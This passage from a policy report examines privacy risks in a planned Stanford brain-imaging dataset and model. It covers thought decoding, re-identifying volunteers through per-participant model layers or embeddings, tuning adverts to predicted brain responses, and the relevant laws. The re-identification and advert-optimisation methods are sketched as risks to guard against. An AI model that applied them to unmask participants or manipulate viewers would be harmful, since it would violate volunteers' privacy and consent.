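Only four experts joined the final discussion of fMRI and MEG, and they judged each type of data separately. Stanford will have several types from the same person. Pernet and colleagues also advise considering the scanner's field strength, because very detailed fMRI images might show the face, though nobody has yet identified anyone that way. They recommend revising the ratings as technology and databases change, but a dataset that is already public can't be recalled if the risk increases.

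### What decoding could reveal

Someone who identified a volunteer would mostly learn how that person's brain responded to films and tasks. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation notes that researchers can already use brain activity to reconstruct pictures a person has seen, but anyone using a released dataset already knows which pictures the volunteers saw.

Private thoughts are much harder to decode. In 2023, Alexander Huth's group at the University of Texas at Austin trained a decoder on about 16 hours of fMRI from each of three people listening to stories. It could produce the gist of a new story, or of one the person silently imagined. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance, and participants could defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. The group has since cut the scanning needed from a new person to about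 an hour by adapting a decoder trained on others.

Stanford's volunteers will cooperate, and each may give four times as much fMRI data as Huth's did. If the recordings were released with the films, anyone could train a decoder for a volunteer's brain. They would still need that person in a scanner to decode new thoughts, but they could apply better decoders to the old recordings, perhaps to look for wandering thoughts or unspoken reactions to a scene. Naming animals to resist a decoder works only during the scan, so it can't protect volunteers from a method invented ten years later.

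### What a released model could disclose

A model can also reveal something about the people it was trained on. In Stanford's model, the most revealing part would be any final layer fitted to one participant, since it describes where and how strongly that person's brain responds. Someone with a recording of a named volunteer watching a film could run the film through all 100 participants' layers and see which one predicts the recording best. The team could avoid this by releasing only the shared network and a layer for a typical person, but researchers who study individual differences would lose the part they need most.

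Sharing a network's compressed description of a scan instead of the scan itself still puts privacy at risk. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) used five existing networks to turn structural scans into lists of 384 to 2,048 numbers. With the most revealing network, the list most similar to a given scan's list came from the same person up to 99% of the time in a dataset of 69 people, and more than 90% of the time in one of 150. Nobody had trained these networks to recognise people, or on these scans. The test was fairly easy, because there was always another scan of the same person to find. The lists could also be used to predict a person's recorded sex with 91 to 96% accuracy.

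### Tuning adverts to a predicted brain

A general model could affect people whose brains were never recorded. An advertiser could make 1,000 versions of an advert, run them through the model and keep the one with the strongest predicted response in brain areas linked to reward or emotion. It could then vary that advert and repeat the process.

There is little evidence that this would work well today. TRIBE's predicted overall response did not show which parts of YouTube videos people replay. Online platforms can already test adverts on real viewers and count the clicks, so a brain model would be more useful for unreleased material, such as a new film trailer.

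Meta released TRIBE v2's weights and code under a CC BY-NC licence, which lets others use and adapt them for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. An agency that used the model for a client's campaign would break those terms, but nobody could tell from the finished advert. The licence doesn't restrict Meta itself, which earns most of its money from advertising. Stanford has promised "open-source" models, but the standard definition of open source doesn't allow a ban on commercial use, so the team would need a different kind of licence to impose one.

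### Which rules apply

The Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on research on people, requires informed consent and review by an ethics board. It formally covers federally funded research. Private donors are paying for Stanford's project, but the team is seeking a review board's approval anyway.

The Common Rule gives volunteers little control over later uses of their data. Other researchers can use the data without new consent or review if they can't readily work out who the participants are, and each review board decides what "readily" means. Jwa and colleagues concluded that scans with the faces removed meet this standard. The original consent form may therefore be the only chance volunteers get to accept or refuse wider sharing. They can leave the study later, but Stanford couldn't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

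In early 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed a stricter data access policy for the research it funds. The policy might require scientists to share brain scans only under controlled access and only with certain countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human data access policy* (2026). Anita Jwa, who works in Poldrack's laboratory, objected that the draft didn't match the risks of properly de-identified scans. The policy might not apply to a privately funded project.

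Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer-privacy laws in 2024. Colorado requires companies to get consent before processing neural data, but only if the data is used, or meant to be used, to identify people. Californians can tell companies to limit how they use neural data. Both laws largely exempt research that follows the Common Rule, and California's applies mainly to for-profit businesses, so neither is likely to give Stanford's volunteers much protection. California also excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so a model's prediction of how someone's brain would respond to an advert would probably not count as neural data.

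In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, José Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues for rules based on what people do with brain data. He draws on a 2023 case in which Chile's Supreme Court ruled that the headset company Emotiv had failed to protect the brain recordings of a customer, the former senator Guido Girardi. Emotiv had kept the recordings in its cloud and could share them for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved. Muñoz had supported Girardi's side in court. Rules about use could also be written to cover predicted brain responses, which rules about the source of the data tend to miss.

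Three U.S. senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to protect neural data, but as introduced, it would not itself give people new rights over their recordings. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that calls for explicit consent and the protection of mental privacy.

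### What Stanford has and hasn't specified

In its open-science commitments, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute promises to share data and models but doesn't specify:

- which recordings will be public
- whether the team will remove faces, voices and exact ages
- whether users must promise not to identify participants
- what happens to the data of someone who withdraws
- whether released models will include layers fitted to individuals.

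The team may have covered some of this in its application to the review board, even though it hasn't published the details. But it needs to settle these points before the first session, because volunteers can't give informed consent until the terms are written.

The Paris project has been more definite, promising to publish its entire anonymised dataset. Stanford could instead divide its data by risk. Pernet and colleagues rated maps of the areas that a task activates as unlikely to identify anyone, so Stanford could make those public. It could keep structural scans, full recordings and voices under controlled access and require users to sign a contract like B(RAIN)2's *Privacy Policy & Terms of use*, which forbids them to re-identify or contact participants or to pass the data on. A contract can't stop every leak, but it would give Stanford grounds to act against a researcher who breaks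 it.
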